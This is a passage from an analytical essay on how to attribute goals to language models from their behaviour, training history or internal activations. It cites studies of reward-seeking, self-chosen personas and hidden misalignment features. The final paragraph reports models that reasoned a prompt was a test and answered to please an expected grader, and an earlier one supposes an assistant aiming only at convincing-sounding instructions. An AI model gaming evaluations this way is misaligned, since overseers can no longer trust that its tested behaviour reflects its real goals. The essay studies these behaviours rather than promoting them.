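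If a prompt can give an internal state its content, some goals will last for only one conversation. Like the agent's habit of writing "customer_id", such a goal would belong to the agent in that conversation and not to the model, since another copy of the model may be pursuing the opposite goal at the same time. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. A model might choose responses that satisfy users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when it writes code.

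### Goals without a history

One could avoid these questions by attributing goals from behaviour alone, so that a model has whatever goals best predict what it does, however it came to behave that way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a well-known version of this approach, in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires because doing so lets us predict its behaviour.

Attributing goals from behaviour is appealing partly because it doesn't require knowing a model's training history. A customer who downloads a model usually has no record of what its training rewarded, but can watch what it does and watch again after the next update. Knowing the history may not help much either. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, an informal experiment he calls mostly a toy project, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen chat model 60 times, letting it choose its own reward after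 each answer. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models claimed very different identities, ranging from another company's model to the "Guardian Angel of China". Some of them tended to answer yes to any question, so their descriptions of themselves may mean little. Still, someone who knew only the starting model, the prompts and the reward rule could not have predicted which character a given run would produce.

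Behaviour also supports finer attributions than one might expect. Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed and watched what it did, without looking inside it for a goal. This separated two goals that could not be distinguished from ordinary behaviour alone. They had first tested the method on three models, each trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified the right authority.

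It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model has made a mistake or is pursuing a different goal. Suppose the bank's assistant sends 100 of every 1,000 customers instructions that don't work. If its goal is to solve their problems, it has failed those 100 customers. But its behaviour perfectly fits the goal of solving problems except in those 100 cases. We can reject that goal as too complicated, and we would usually be right. The choice is harder when the alternative is simple, such as the goal of sending instructions that sound convincing. The assistant's training history can help us decide between the two goals, because it shows whether anybody checked that the instructions worked.

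Behavioural tests can also miss a disposition that has not yet affected any answer. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. When 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the models' misalignment scores were still zero, so someone attributing goals from the test answers would have found nothing wrong. The scores rose with larger shares of bad examples. A longer or better-chosen list of questions might have revealed a difference at 5 per cent, but the change in activations was visible without anyone having to think of the right question.

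A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, some models reasoned in writing that the contrast looked like a test and chose the users' side because they expected a grader to reward it. Their choices alone would suggest that they aim to please users. If a model doesn't write down its reasoning, only its internal states or its training history could show which goal produced the answer.
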